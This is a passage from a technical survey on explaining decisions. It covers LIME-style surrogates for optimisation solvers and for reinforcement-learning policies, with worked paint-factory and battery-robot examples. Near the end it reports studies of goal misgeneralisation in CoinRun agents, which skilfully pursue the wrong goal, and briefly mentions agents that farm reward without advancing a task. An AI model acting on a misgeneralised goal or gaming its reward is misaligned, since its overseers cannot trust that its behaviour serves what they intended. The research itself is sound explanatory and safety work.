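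Applicants could try to catch such choices by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who collect this information and check it for consistency. If the bank tells one applicant that a rule holds for people like her, the decision for a similar applicant can show that it does not. But the auditor has to find people within the region an explanation covers, and when there are many features and the regions are small, there may be hardly any. The paper proves that the number of queries needed can become impossibly large.

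A regulator with access to the model can check an explanation more easily, because it can test invented applicants. In C-203/22, the Court said that a company claiming that its method is a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a competent court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. If the authority can also run the model, it can enter the applicant's details with a debt of €12,000 and see whether the bank told her the truth.

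## Explaining optimisation algorithms with local surrogates

A delivery company that plans its routes by computer first states its goal, such as delivering to every customer at the lowest total cost without overloading any van. It then runs a solver, a program that searches the permitted plans for the best one it can find. Solvers are optimisers, which are systems that choose from the permitted options an output that scores best, or at least well, on an objective. The input is a problem, with its costs, demands and limits, and the output is a plan.

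People can find a solver hard to understand even when its objective is written down. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) cites an interview study of fifteen optimisation developers that describes the solver as a "magical box", trusted even though it is unclear why it gives a particular answer. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driver's route may result from thousands of search steps that nobody could follow. LIME looks like a natural tool here, since the user can change the costs and limits slightly, run the solver on each altered problem, and fit a linear formula to the results.

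### White paint and blue paint

*Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) shows how this can go wrong in a problem small enough to solve by hand. The solver must maximise $x_1 + x_2$ while keeping $4x_1 + 4.1x_2$ at or below 10 and both variables non-negative.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the tonnes of white and blue paint that a factory makes in a day. Both earn €1,000 a tonne. A tonne of white takes 4 hours on the machine, a tonne of blue takes 4.1, and the machine runs for 10 hours. The best plan is 2.5 tonnes of white and no blue, which earns €2,500.

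This plan is best because 4 is less than 4.1, so an hour spent on white earns slightly more than an hour spent on blue. The plan switches from only white to only blue if blue's machine time drops below 4 hours. The solver returns only white at 4.01 hours and only blue at 3.99. At exactly 4, every way of filling the day is equally good.

Otto and colleagues treated blue's machine time, $a$, as the number that might change. They fitted a separate linear formula for each paint to a few altered problems and got $0.11a$ for white and $0.59a$ for blue.

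| Hours per tonne of blue | Solver: white, blue | Fitted formulas: white, blue |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90 | 0, 2.56 | 0.43, 2.30 |
| 3.99 | 0, 2.51 | 0.44, 2.35 |
| 4.01 | 2.50, 0 | 0.44, 2.37 |
| 4.10 | 2.50, 0 | 0.45, 2.42 |
| 4.50 | 2.50, 0 | 0.50, 2.66 |

At the actual value of 4.1, the formulas predict 0.45 tonnes of white and 2.42 of blue. That would take 11.7 hours, when the day has only ten, and earn about €2,870, which no permitted plan can do. The predicted amount of blue also rises with $a$, which implies that the factory makes more blue paint when blue becomes slower to make.

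Some of this is bad fitting. Neither formula has an intercept, so both lines must pass through zero, and since amounts of paint can't be negative, neither line can slope downwards. A small sample can also contain too many problems from one side of the flip. With many values of blue's machine time spread evenly from 3.6 to 4.6, equal weights and an intercept, the formula for white rises with that time and the formula for blue falls, as they should. At 4.1 they predict 1.5 tonnes of white and 1.05 of blue, which would take 10.3 hours. This plan nearly fits into the day, but it is still an average of white-only and blue-only plans, and the factory should make white alone.

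Narrowing the neighbourhood removes the surrogate's error but also makes the explanation less informative. If every altered problem sets blue's machine time between 4.05 and 4.15, the solver always returns the same plan, and the surrogate matches it perfectly with a weight of zero on that time. A manager who reads that weight won't learn that making blue about 2.5 per cent faster would be enough to replace the whole day's production.

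The profit is much easier to fit than the plan, because it hardly changes where the plan flips. It is €2,506 at 3.99 hours and €2,500 at 4.01. In general, if only the costs or prices in a problem change, the best total never jumps, because the best plan switches only where two plans have equal totals. A surrogate can therefore predict the total well and still be badly wrong about which plan the solver will choose.

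An optimiser's choice can also change and then change back as one input grows. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) gives a small example that can be read as a purchasing problem. A buyer must order from exactly two of three suppliers, who charge 3, 1 and 2, and needs at least 10 units in total. The third supplier delivers 3 units, and suppose that the first delivers 8. If the second can deliver only 1 unit, the cheapest sufficient pair is the first and third. If it can deliver 3, the cheapest pair is the first and second, and if it can deliver 8, the second and third. The third supplier therefore gets an order, loses it and gets it back as the second supplier's capacity grows, a pattern that no single weight on that capacity can describe.

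### Fitting the formulas together

Otto and colleagues' remedy is CLEMO (Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization), which fits the formulas jointly instead of one by one. Let $\theta$ be the data of a problem and $h(\theta)$ the solver's output, which includes both the plan and its value on the objective. The surrogate $g$ predicts both, with $g_x$ for the plan and $g_f$ for the value. Otto and colleagues call the surrogate coherent for a problem if

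$$f(g_x(\theta);\theta) = g_f(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_x(\theta) \in \mathbb{X}(\theta),$$

where $f$ is the objective and $\mathbb{X}(\theta)$ is the set of permitted plans. The first condition requires the predicted plan to be worth what the surrogate predicts. The second requires the predicted plan to respect the limits.

Like LIME, CLEMO makes altered copies $\theta^i$ of the original problem and gives each a kernel weight $w^i$. It then looks for the surrogate that minimises

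$$\sum_{i} w^i \Bigl( \lVert g(\theta^i) - h(\theta^i)\rVert^2 + R_C(g(\theta^i)) \Bigr).$$

The squared error is the ordinary misfit between surrogate and solver. The second term is a penalty for incoherence:

$$R_C(g(\theta)) = \lambda_1\bigl(g_f(\theta) - f(g_x(\theta);\theta)\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\,\delta\bigl(g_x(\theta),\mathbb{X}(\theta)\bigr).$$

Here $\delta$ adds up the amounts by which the predicted plan breaks each limit, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each kind of incoherence counts. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a van uses a particular road, CLEMO fits logistic regressions and replaces the squared error with a measure suited to probabilities. Otto and colleagues use a penalty because a linear surrogate that meets both conditions for every altered problem may not exist.

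To compute the penalty, the user needs the problem written in mathematical form. The solver can remain a black box and need not find the best plan, so CLEMO also works for heuristics. These are programs that return a good plan when finding the best one would take too long.

In the paint example, the separate formulas meet the first condition, since 0.45 and 2.42 tonnes would indeed earn €2,870. Otto and colleagues prove that separate least-squares fits always meet this condition if the objective is linear and its coefficients stay fixed. The paint formulas fail the second condition by 1.7 hours.

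But a surrogate can meet both conditions and still be wrong about the solver. A plan of 1.25 tonnes of white and 1.22 of blue fits into ten hours, and a surrogate that predicts this plan with a profit of €2,470 gets no penalty, although the solver would return only white. A surrogate that always predicts no paint and no profit is also coherent. The penalty rules out impossible predictions, but the squared error has to make the surrogate match the solver.

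Otto and colleagues compared CLEMO with separate LIME-style fits on three kinds of problem. The first was finding the cheapest path through a network in which one number shifts the costs of the connections. The second was the knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load. They made 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each and allowed fractions of an item. The third was routing four vans from one depot to serve 16 clients, with Google's OR-Tools heuristic given five seconds to find routes. Each cell of the table shows the figure for the separate fits, then the figure for CLEMO, and lower figures are better.

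| Problem | Prediction error | Mismatch between plan and value | Broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 648 → 646 | 112.52 → 6.91 | 54.55 → 21.08 |
| Knapsack, values unrelated to weights | 437 → 479 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 5.49 → 0.01 |
| Knapsack, three types with related values and weights | 1,061–1,111 → 1,189–1,241 | 0.70–1.39 → 0.27–0.58 | 8.94–9.90 → 0.03–0.04 |
| Vehicle routing | 1,207 → 1,198 | 12.35 → 11.77 | 802.55 → 780.26 |

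CLEMO did best on the knapsack problems, where its predicted loads almost always fitted into the bag, but its prediction error was larger. Otto and colleagues put the increase at roughly 20 per cent, but it is 10 to 12 per cent in their own figures. On the shortest-path problem, CLEMO removed most of the mismatch and more than half of the broken limits with almost no loss of accuracy.

The routing result is much weaker than the paper's phrase "significantly more coherent" suggests. The measure of broken limits fell by less than 3 per cent, so the predicted choices were about as far from forming permitted routes as before. One possible cause is that the fitting program starts from the separate fits and stops after at most 1,000 steps, which may be too few to move far from them in a problem with so many interlocking limits.

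Some of the routing explanation was sensible. The total cost depended mainly on the distances to clients far from the depot. A van was less likely to drive home directly from client 2 if that leg became more expensive, and more likely to if the leg home from client 8 became more expensive. This looks like another comparison, here between the two clients as a van's last stop.

Otto and colleagues also fitted a separate decision tree to each output in the knapsack problems. The trees predicted the solver's output better than either linear method but broke the limits far more, with a score of 22.50 on the first type of knapsack against 5.49 for the separate linear fits. Using a more flexible surrogate does not make the predictions coherent with one another when each output is fitted separately.

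The explanations varied when Otto and colleagues drew new samples. They measured how much ten explanations of the same knapsack problem agreed on the most important data, on a scale from 0 to 5. CLEMO scored between 2.26 and 3.38, and the separate linear fits scored between 2.44 and 3.40. Two explanations of the same problem therefore shared only about half to two-thirds of their most important entries, and coherence didn't improve the agreement.

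These explanations may also be hard to use. A knapsack problem with 25 items has 50 inputs, a value and a weight for each item, and the surrogate predicts 26 quantities, so it has 1,300 weights. LIME's limit of $K$ parts would shorten the list, but the experiments didn't use one. If the solver may take fractions of items, the exact reason for the load fits in a sentence. The best load comes from taking items in order of value per kilogram until the bag is full, so an item is in the bag because its ratio is higher than those of the items left out.

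### Shadow prices

Long before LIME, operations researchers, who study decisions like these mathematically, were asking how solutions depend on data, which they call sensitivity analysis. In 1995, Harvey Wagner published a method that Otto and colleagues describe as something of a global predecessor of LIME. He altered the data of problems such as the knapsack at random, following a bell curve, and fitted a linear regression to the best achievable value. That value changes smoothly with the data, so fitting it is the easier half of the task.

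Linear problems without whole-number requirements often need no fitted surrogate, because their mathematics supplies exact answers. The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best total improves as the limit is relaxed. An extra machine hour yields a quarter of a tonne of white paint, so its shadow price is €250. The factory makes no blue because a tonne takes 4.1 machine hours, worth €1,025 at that price, and earns only €1,000. Blue would become worth making if its profit rose above €1,025 or its machine time fell below 4 hours, but the fitted formulas contained neither these thresholds nor the shadow price.

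Sensitivity reports usually also give the range over which a shadow price holds. Suppose the factory can sell at most 3 tonnes of white a day. The price of €250 then holds up to 12 hours of machine time, after which an extra hour goes into blue and is worth €244. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that surrogates in machine learning lack such a stated domain of validity. Fellahi describes a related field, parametric programming, which divides all possible data into regions where the solution keeps the same structure. In the paint problem, varying blue's machine time gives two such regions, which meet at 4 hours.

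Exact tools can also mislead. Fellahi warns that different solvers may return different shadow prices for the same problem, or a meaningless zero. Suppose each machine hour requires an operator hour, and ten of each are available. An extra machine hour is then worth nothing without an extra operator hour, while losing a machine hour costs €250. Depending on its method, a solver may report €250 for the machine and zero for the operator, the reverse, or a split between them. Fellahi's library is designed to report such a value only when it is justified for the given problem and solver.

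Whole-number requirements cause more trouble because a price per hour describes their effects poorly. If the factory can sell only whole tonnes, ten hours are enough for two tonnes, an eleventh hour adds nothing, and a twelfth makes a third tonne possible.

Aydın and colleagues complain instead that shadow prices suit analysts but mean little to a nurse who wants to know why she got the night shift. Someone would have to translate the price for her by explaining which resource was scarce and why that affected her. This is a fair criticism of handing her the report, but the translation can at least start from something correct, whereas a surrogate's numbers have to be checked first. Aydın and colleagues warn that a decision tree fitted to a solver's routes might present two routes as similar in cost when one of them breaks a delivery deadline. They want users of such surrogates to test whether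 the predicted plans are permitted and how good they are, as well as how often they match the solver's.

### The smallest change that would alter the plan

Another approach is counterfactual explanation, which finds the smallest change in the data that would give the solution a desired property. In an example from Goerigk and colleagues, a health authority uses a solver to decide where to open clinics, and the people of one district ask why they didn't get one. An answer might be that the solution would have included a clinic there if the district's population had been 10 per cent higher.

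The residents can't do much about the size of their population, so the answer offers them little recourse, but it does let them challenge the decision. If the authority used an old census and the district has grown by 12 per cent since, they have a good case.

Goerigk and colleagues study the weak form of the question, which asks for a change that gives at least one best solution the desired property. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if the costs need to change at all, the nearest change makes the desired solution tie with another. For changes in a limit, the nearest change makes some candidate solution meet the limit exactly. In the paint problem, the smallest change in blue's machine time that makes blue part of a best plan is from 4.1 to 4, where the two paints tie. The solver might still return white at 4, so the manager can count on blue only below 4.

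These explanations are therefore found at the same jumps that spoil a linear fit. Which change is smallest depends on which data the analyst allows to vary. For the factory, "Blue would need to take 4 hours", "white would need to take 4.1 hours" and "blue would need to earn €1,025" are all correct answers. The refused loan applicant also had several correct answers, depending on whom she compared herself with.

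Finding the smallest change can be far harder than solving the original problem, because each candidate change creates a new problem to solve. For linear problems without whole-number decisions, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, found that one of their three types of counterfactual takes about as long to compute as the original solution. Problems with whole-number decisions are much harder. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, developed exact methods that allow changes to both the objective and the constraints, but Goerigk and colleagues report that these methods can solve only small cases. Even if only one constraint can change, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the usual hard problems of scheduling and routing.

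Goerigk and colleagues therefore fit a surrogate, a decision tree that predicts from the data whether a best solution would have the desired property. They place its splits where solutions can tie or just meet a limit. They then search the tree for a small change, which takes much less time than searching the original problem. In experiments on knapsack and facility location problems, this produced good counterfactuals significantly faster than the available alternatives. The surrogate only helps find a candidate. The explanation the residents get is a claim about the solver's problem. The authority can test it by solving the problem again with the larger population, though it is harder to confirm that no smaller change would have worked.

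### Why not the other plan?

People who question a plan often have another one in mind. For example, a driver who knows the area expects route A but gets route B. According to Aydın and colleagues, telling the driver that route A has construction work today may be enough of an explanation. They describe a method by Schild and colleagues that looks for a small set of traffic conditions sufficient to explain why a recommended route differs from the best route on empty roads.

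Such questions can generally be answered by adding the user's preference to the problem as a further requirement, solving it again, and comparing the two plans. If the paint manager asks why there is no blue in the plan, the analyst can require one tonne of it. The remaining 5.9 hours are enough for 1.475 tonnes of white, and the profit falls from €2,500 to €2,475. The manager may decide that a tonne of blue is worth the €25 it would cost. This comparison takes one extra run of the solver, while a LIME-style fit takes about a thousand, and the answer is exact. If the new problem has no solution, the manager learns that any plan that meets her preference would break some other limit.

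Sometimes the comparison shows that there was no reason to prefer one plan to another. If the factory can make only whole tonnes, it can make two tonnes of white, two of blue or one of each within ten hours, and all three plans earn €2,000. The objective explains why the factory makes two tonnes but not why they are white. That depends on the solver's mechanism, perhaps on the order in which it tries the options, and another solver with the same objective might return blue. A similar case can arise when a solver stops early. Without the whole-tonne restriction, a day of blue alone earns 2.4 per cent less than a day of white, so a solver that accepts any plan within 3 per cent of the best could return blue. It would then be wrong to say that the factory was making blue because it was the most profitable choice.

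Another option is to compare a solution with past decisions. In *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2024) count a solution as more explainable the more it resembles solutions that people used in similar situations, and they trade this resemblance off against the objective. A dispatcher may accept a familiar route more readily, but familiarity is part of why the solver produced that route only if the solver's objective rewards it.

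### Which variables matter to a known goal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested applying LIME's idea to a system that answers questions about how to reach a given goal. He starts from a design called the "Counterfactually Unread Agent", which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating the reader. Such a system could find the value of one variable that would maximise a given utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Armstrong proposes searching across many variables to find which of them matter most for that score. The user would get a list much like LIME's, but it would show what affects the goal rather than what affected one particular output.

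This only works if the user can state the utility function, and the ranking also depends on how far each variable can move. In the paint factory, a 2 per cent improvement in white's machine time raises the profit by €51, and the same improvement in the length of the working day raises it by €50. Improving blue's machine time by 2 per cent gains nothing, because blue still takes more than 4 hours. With improvements of 10 per cent, the gains are €278, €250 and €210, so blue's machine time becomes nearly as important as the others, although neither the goal nor the factory has changed. A useful ranking would have to include the range of changes it assumes.

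The factory's plan is meant to earn as much as possible in ten hours. Anyone can read this in the statement of the problem, without Armstrong's list or a LIME surrogate. Aydın and colleagues argue that people affected by a schedule often need this kind of answer. If a hospital postpones an operation because the only available anaesthetist is treating a trauma case, the patient should hear that the hospital followed a clinical priority rule. A surrogate fitted to the hospital's schedules might show that her date depends on the number of anaesthetists. For a heuristic that no exact theory covers, a surrogate may be the most practical way to find such dependences. It would not supply the priority rule, but the hospital knows that rule because its staff wrote it into the problem. For an agent that has learned its behaviour, there may be no problem statement to consult.

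## Explaining agents that choose one action after another

A solver works from a written objective and returns a whole plan. A robot or a game-playing program instead chooses one action, observes the result and chooses again. Engineers often build such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward is a number that the engineers attach to events such as scoring a point. Training produces a policy, the rule for picking an action in each state. The state is the agent's input at one moment, such as a list of sensor readings or a frame of a video game.

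When people ask why a robot turned left, they often want to know what the turn was supposed to achieve. The engineers who wrote the agent's reward know what they wanted it to pursue, but the policy is usually a neural network, and its internal numbers don't show in readable form what it learned to pursue. LIME was designed for classifiers, whose outputs don't affect their next inputs.

### A policy as a classifier

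LIME works on a policy without changes if the user treats each action as a class, as Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) do in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. LIME's weights then show which parts of the current state favour a given action. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) mentions an earlier use of LIME on a policy that docks an autonomous ship.

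Suppose a robot has to leave a building and its battery is at 30 per cent. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 10. If the robot heads there directly, it has a 40 per cent chance of arriving before the battery runs out. There is a charger next to it, and charging first costs 1 but raises the chance to 95 per cent. The expected rewards are

$$Q(\text{exit}) = 0.40\times 10 = 4, \qquad Q(\text{charge}) = 0.95\times 10 - 1 = 8.5.$$

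$Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the given action now and follows its policy afterwards. A robot that compares $Q$ for its two possible actions will choose to charge.

Suppose also that each further percentage point of battery adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of reaching the exit directly. At 60 per cent battery, that chance is 85 per cent and the two actions are equally good. The robot's policy is therefore to charge below 60 per cent and head for the exit otherwise. If LIME sorts battery levels into four equal bins, it compares the bin from 25 to 50 per cent, where the robot always charges, with the other three, where it charges about half the time. The battery level gets a weight of about 0.5 towards charging, and irrelevant columns get weights near zero. The user learns that the robot charged because its battery was low.

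This correctly states what the action depended on, but it omits the exit, the penalty for charging and both probabilities of arriving. If the penalty were 6, charging would have an expected reward of 3.5, and the robot would do better to head straight for the exit. LIME can't reveal this, because the penalty is part of the robot's environment and not an entry in the state. The trained policy would also keep charging under the higher penalty until someone retrained it. LIME can't distinguish systems that behave identically, so it would give the same explanation for a robot that followed a stored instruction to charge below 60 per cent without comparing any futures.

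Many agents output a $Q$-value for every action, and a user could fit LIME to those values instead. However, $Q(\text{charge})$ is 8.5 at every battery level in this example, so LIME would give the battery level a weight of zero even though it determines the action. The difference between the two $Q$-values is a better target for explaining the choice because it does depend on the battery, falling by 0.15 with each percentage point. The user would probably learn more, though, from seeing the figures 8.5 and 4 and a description of what is likely to happen after each action.

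### From single explanations to rules

Tappler and colleagues use LIME as one step in LEGIBLE, a system for finding weaknesses in a policy. They trained agents on six levels of the game Pac-Man and five driving simulations. For each agent, they recorded 600 episodes (complete runs of the task) and applied LIME to a sample of the decisions. They added up LIME's weights to find which features mattered most for taking or avoiding each action. A rule-learning program then searched for short rules that matched the agent's recorded behaviour, favouring features that LIME had marked as important.

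One rule for Pac-Man was not to go north if there was a wall and no food in that direction. The same should hold for the other three directions, so the program rotated the rule to cover them. The researchers then ran the agent again and blocked any action that the rotated rules forbade. If the reward rose significantly, they concluded that the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its rotated versions.

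In Pac-Man, 8 to 16 per cent of LEGIBLE's rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4 per cent of random ones. In the five driving simulations, 5 to 16 per cent of LEGIBLE's rule sets did so, but random rules did better in three of the simulations. The significance threshold was 0.05, so a few per cent of useless rules would pass by chance, and the 5 per cent in one of the highway simulations is hardly evidence that LEGIBLE found real weaknesses there.

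Combining the successful rules produced more impressive gains. On the full-sized Pac-Man level with capsules, it raised the average reward from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the agent for twice as long gave an average of 1,552. These experiments show that a LIME-guided search can lead to useful repairs, but they don't isolate LIME's contribution, because even the random rules used lengths and feature values taken from rules that LIME had helped to find. A rule can also improve an agent without being the reason for any of its actions.

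In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) took inspiration from LIME but fitted a single decision tree to the whole policy. They tested their system, PolicyExplainer, in small or simplified environments, so they could list every state and let the tree memorise the policy, with at least 99 per cent agreement. To answer "why this action?", PolicyExplainer shows the conditions along the tree's path for the current state. To answer "why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the two sets of conditions side by side. To answer "when?", it shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

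In one test case, Mishra and colleagues used a robot that can carry two boxes but always delivers one before picking up the next. PolicyExplainer's explanation is that the robot picks up a box only when it is holding nothing. This corrects a user who expected it to carry two, but it restates the puzzling behaviour without explaining it. According to Mishra and colleagues, training had made the robot cautious, and the tree does not show this.

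Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with written explanations of the same policies, and all ten preferred PolicyExplainer. Three HIV researchers, who tried it on a policy for prescribing drugs, also found it easier to use. The students rated how understandable the explanations were but did not have to predict anything, so the study provides little evidence of what they had understood. All ten found it helpful that PolicyExplainer also showed the agent's later steps and its current subgoal, such as picking up a passenger, neither of which a LIME explanation includes.

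When a surrogate explains a policy, its errors can also differ greatly in their consequences, a problem that hardly comes up with classifiers. If the surrogate sends the robot straight to the exit when the policy would charge, the mistake lowers expected reward by 0.15 at 59 per cent battery and by 4.5 at 30 per cent, yet LIME's squared error treats the two alike. Deproost and colleagues take the consequences into account. Their method divides the states into regions with one linear formula each, then uses the $Q$-values that the agent learned in training to decide where a formula is doing badly and needs a new region. They report that a reasonably small set of formulas comes close to the original policy on several standard tasks. However, their criterion picks out the states with the lowest values, and a value can be low because every action there is poor rather than because the formula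 chose the wrong one.

### Heatmaps of Atari agents

Researchers have made many heatmaps, which they call saliency maps, for agents that play video games from the screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at a pool of 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Forty of these claims offered explanations of the agent's behaviour, beyond describing what it attended to. Only three claims were tested further.

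Atrey and colleagues' main example is Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce behind it. Heatmaps of a trained agent lit up at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel by reflecting the pattern of bricks, and in another test they also reflected the ball and paddle. If the agent aimed at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not.

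Atrey and colleagues distinguish changing the pixels from changing the game. Greying out a patch of the screen, as LIME does, produces an image that the game would never draw. Moving the bricks inside the game produces a valid image of a different situation, and claims about tunnels are about such situations. LIME was not among the three kinds of heatmap they tested, but the same objection applies to it. They conclude that heatmaps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which someone must then test by changing the game.

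*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared LIME with four other saliency map methods on agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. One test replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A saliency map that reflects what the agent learned should change drastically under this test.

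On one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two heatmaps, LIME's maps stayed very similar after the randomisation. This is probably because LIME colours whole patches. A segmentation program draws their borders from the picture alone, so the borders stay in place whatever the network has learned. If so, the similarity reflects the look of the maps more than the weights LIME gives the patches. Even so, a neat outline around a ghost could mislead readers into thinking that the agent recognises ghosts.

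A second test began with a blank or scrambled screen and uncovered pixels 84 at a time, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest. If the ranking was right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this in two ways, because a $Q$-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. In Pac-Man, a nearby ghost may lower the value of every move without favouring any of them. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two measures, so a heatmap that correctly shows why the agent expects a low score may explain poorly why it turned left.

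Huber and colleagues also tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the methods to tune them for the comparison. They note that LIME depends heavily on how the segmentation program divides the screen. They also say that people often adjust settings until the map looks sensible, but this doesn't ensure that the map matches how the agent chooses its actions.

### Explanations that cover more than one step

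A single action can look reasonable even when the sequence makes no sense. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to attack simulated computer networks. They warn of agents that repeatedly make a low-value connection to collect reward without advancing the attack. They describe LIME's explanations as static because the explanations ignore dependencies over time.

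The same action can also serve different purposes at different moments. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) tests its method on a simulated workshop where making one item uses up others. In one version, item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and item 3 requires an item 4. An agent that starts with nothing makes item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again, then item 1. It makes the first item 4 to use in item 3 and the second to use in item 1. LIME would explain each of these two actions by the items present or missing at that point, and the reader would have to work out the purposes from knowledge of the workshop.

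Topin and Veloso explain an agent with a graph of its whole policy. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to another group. Their program first groups states by the action the agent takes, then splits a group whenever a feature makes a large difference to the reward the agent can expect. For the battery robot, the graph might have an arrow from "battery low" to "charged" and another from "charged" to "at the exit".

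They tested the method on workshops with 15 items and so 32,768 states. Given only a tenth of the states that don't end the task, the program still correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93 per cent of the time. It also predicted the agent's later actions without error when each action had only one possible result. When results depended on chance, its predictions became less accurate with each step further ahead. The workshop is a clean, artificial world of yes-or-no features, which suits a method that splits on them.

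*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) defines "local" differently from LIME. LIME's neighbours are states that resemble the current one, so for the robot at 30 per cent they include the robot at 40 per cent. Luss and colleagues instead use states a few moves ahead, such as the robot standing at the charger. Their method finds the most likely routes between states under the policy and groups states that likely routes connect. In each group it then identifies "strategic states", which many of the routes out of the group pass through. In a grid of four connected rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doorways.

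Luss and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise an agent's goal. They trained one Pac-Man agent with rewards only for eating food and another only for catching the ghost. After removing duplicate responses, they had 32 participants. Each saw ten explanations based on strategic states and ten based on a decision tree that grouped states by action, and had to say whether the agent was eating or hunting. Participants were right significantly more often with the strategic states, and they called fewer than 5 per cent of those explanations unclear, against more than 25 per cent for the tree. They knew that there were only two possible goals, which made the task much easier than naming an unknown one.

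*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) keeps LIME's idea of examining similar states but does not use a surrogate. It starts from one state and changes one feature by one step at a time, querying the policy after each change. It continues outwards from every state where the action stays the same. This finds the exact connected region in which the agent would take the same action, and the smallest changes that would make it act differently. For the battery robot, the region would contain every level below 60 per cent, and the smallest change would be a rise to 60, a threshold that LIME's four bins would hide.

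The main test was a simulated taxi that fetches a passenger on a five-by-five grid. When the taxi stood at the passenger's location, the trained agent picked the passenger up, and the region contained just three states, which differed only in the destination. This is correct, because a pick-up depends on everything in the state except the destination. In another state, the trained agent drove south towards the passenger, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north from that same state, and any single change to the state altered its action.

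A small region can indicate either precision or confusion, and to tell which, the user must already know which actions ought to be sensitive. The method also needs discrete, meaningful features and becomes slow when regions are large. It agrees perfectly with the policy because it reports only what the policy did when queried. Like LIME, though, it describes which states lead to an action but not the action's consequences.

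### When two goals recommend the same action

An agent can behave as its engineers intended in training and still pursue a different goal. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

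This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills, such as avoiding monsters, but uses them to reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the result with an agent that typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. Scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training was enough to fix the problem, and the agent then found coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which the agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no information about reward there.

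Watching the agent in training could not have revealed the difference, because "go to the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same actions there. LIME does better only if the two goals would lead to different actions on some of its altered copies. Blanking out the coin is a poor test. An agent whose goal is the end will keep going right, but so may an agent whose goal is the coin, if it has learned that coins are always on the right. In both cases the coin's patch would get a weight near zero.

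Moving the coin is a better test, but only if the two goals then require different actions. If the coin is a little nearer on the agent's path, both agents still run to the right. The coin has to be behind the agent or on a ledge that the agent would otherwise pass. LIME's usual procedure for images doesn't move anything, so someone would have to build a representation that includes the coin's position.

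If LIME works from a table of positions, the result depends on how the columns are defined. Suppose one column gives the coin's distance ahead of the agent. This distance is never negative in training, and LIME draws its values from the training data, so none of its copies puts the coin behind the agent. Now suppose instead that the coin, the agent and the wall have separate columns, and that levels differ in length. LIME draws each column independently, so some copies will combine a coin at position 50 with an agent at 70 and a wall at 90. An agent whose goal is the coin should then turn back, while one whose goal is the wall should keep going. Critics of LIME object to unrealistic copies like these, but here only such copies could expose the wrong goal. However, the agent has never met such a state, so it might also do something that fits neither goal.

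### One policy, several goals

Even someone who knew what an agent would do in every possible state might not know its goal. Armstrong, the safety researcher who proposed ranking variables by their effect on a known goal, and Sören Mindermann split an agent into a reward $R$, which stands for what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. Their paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that many different pairs of planner and reward give the same policy.

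The battery robot charges below 60 per cent and otherwise heads for the exit. At least four pairs fit this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | Why it charges at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total expected reward | 10 for the exit, −1 for charging | 8.5 is more than 4 |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for charging below 60 per cent or heading for the exit otherwise, 0 for anything else | 1 is more than 0 |
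| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for those same actions, 0 for anything else | −1 is less than 0 |
| Charges below 60 per cent whatever the reward | Any reward at all | The reward plays no part |

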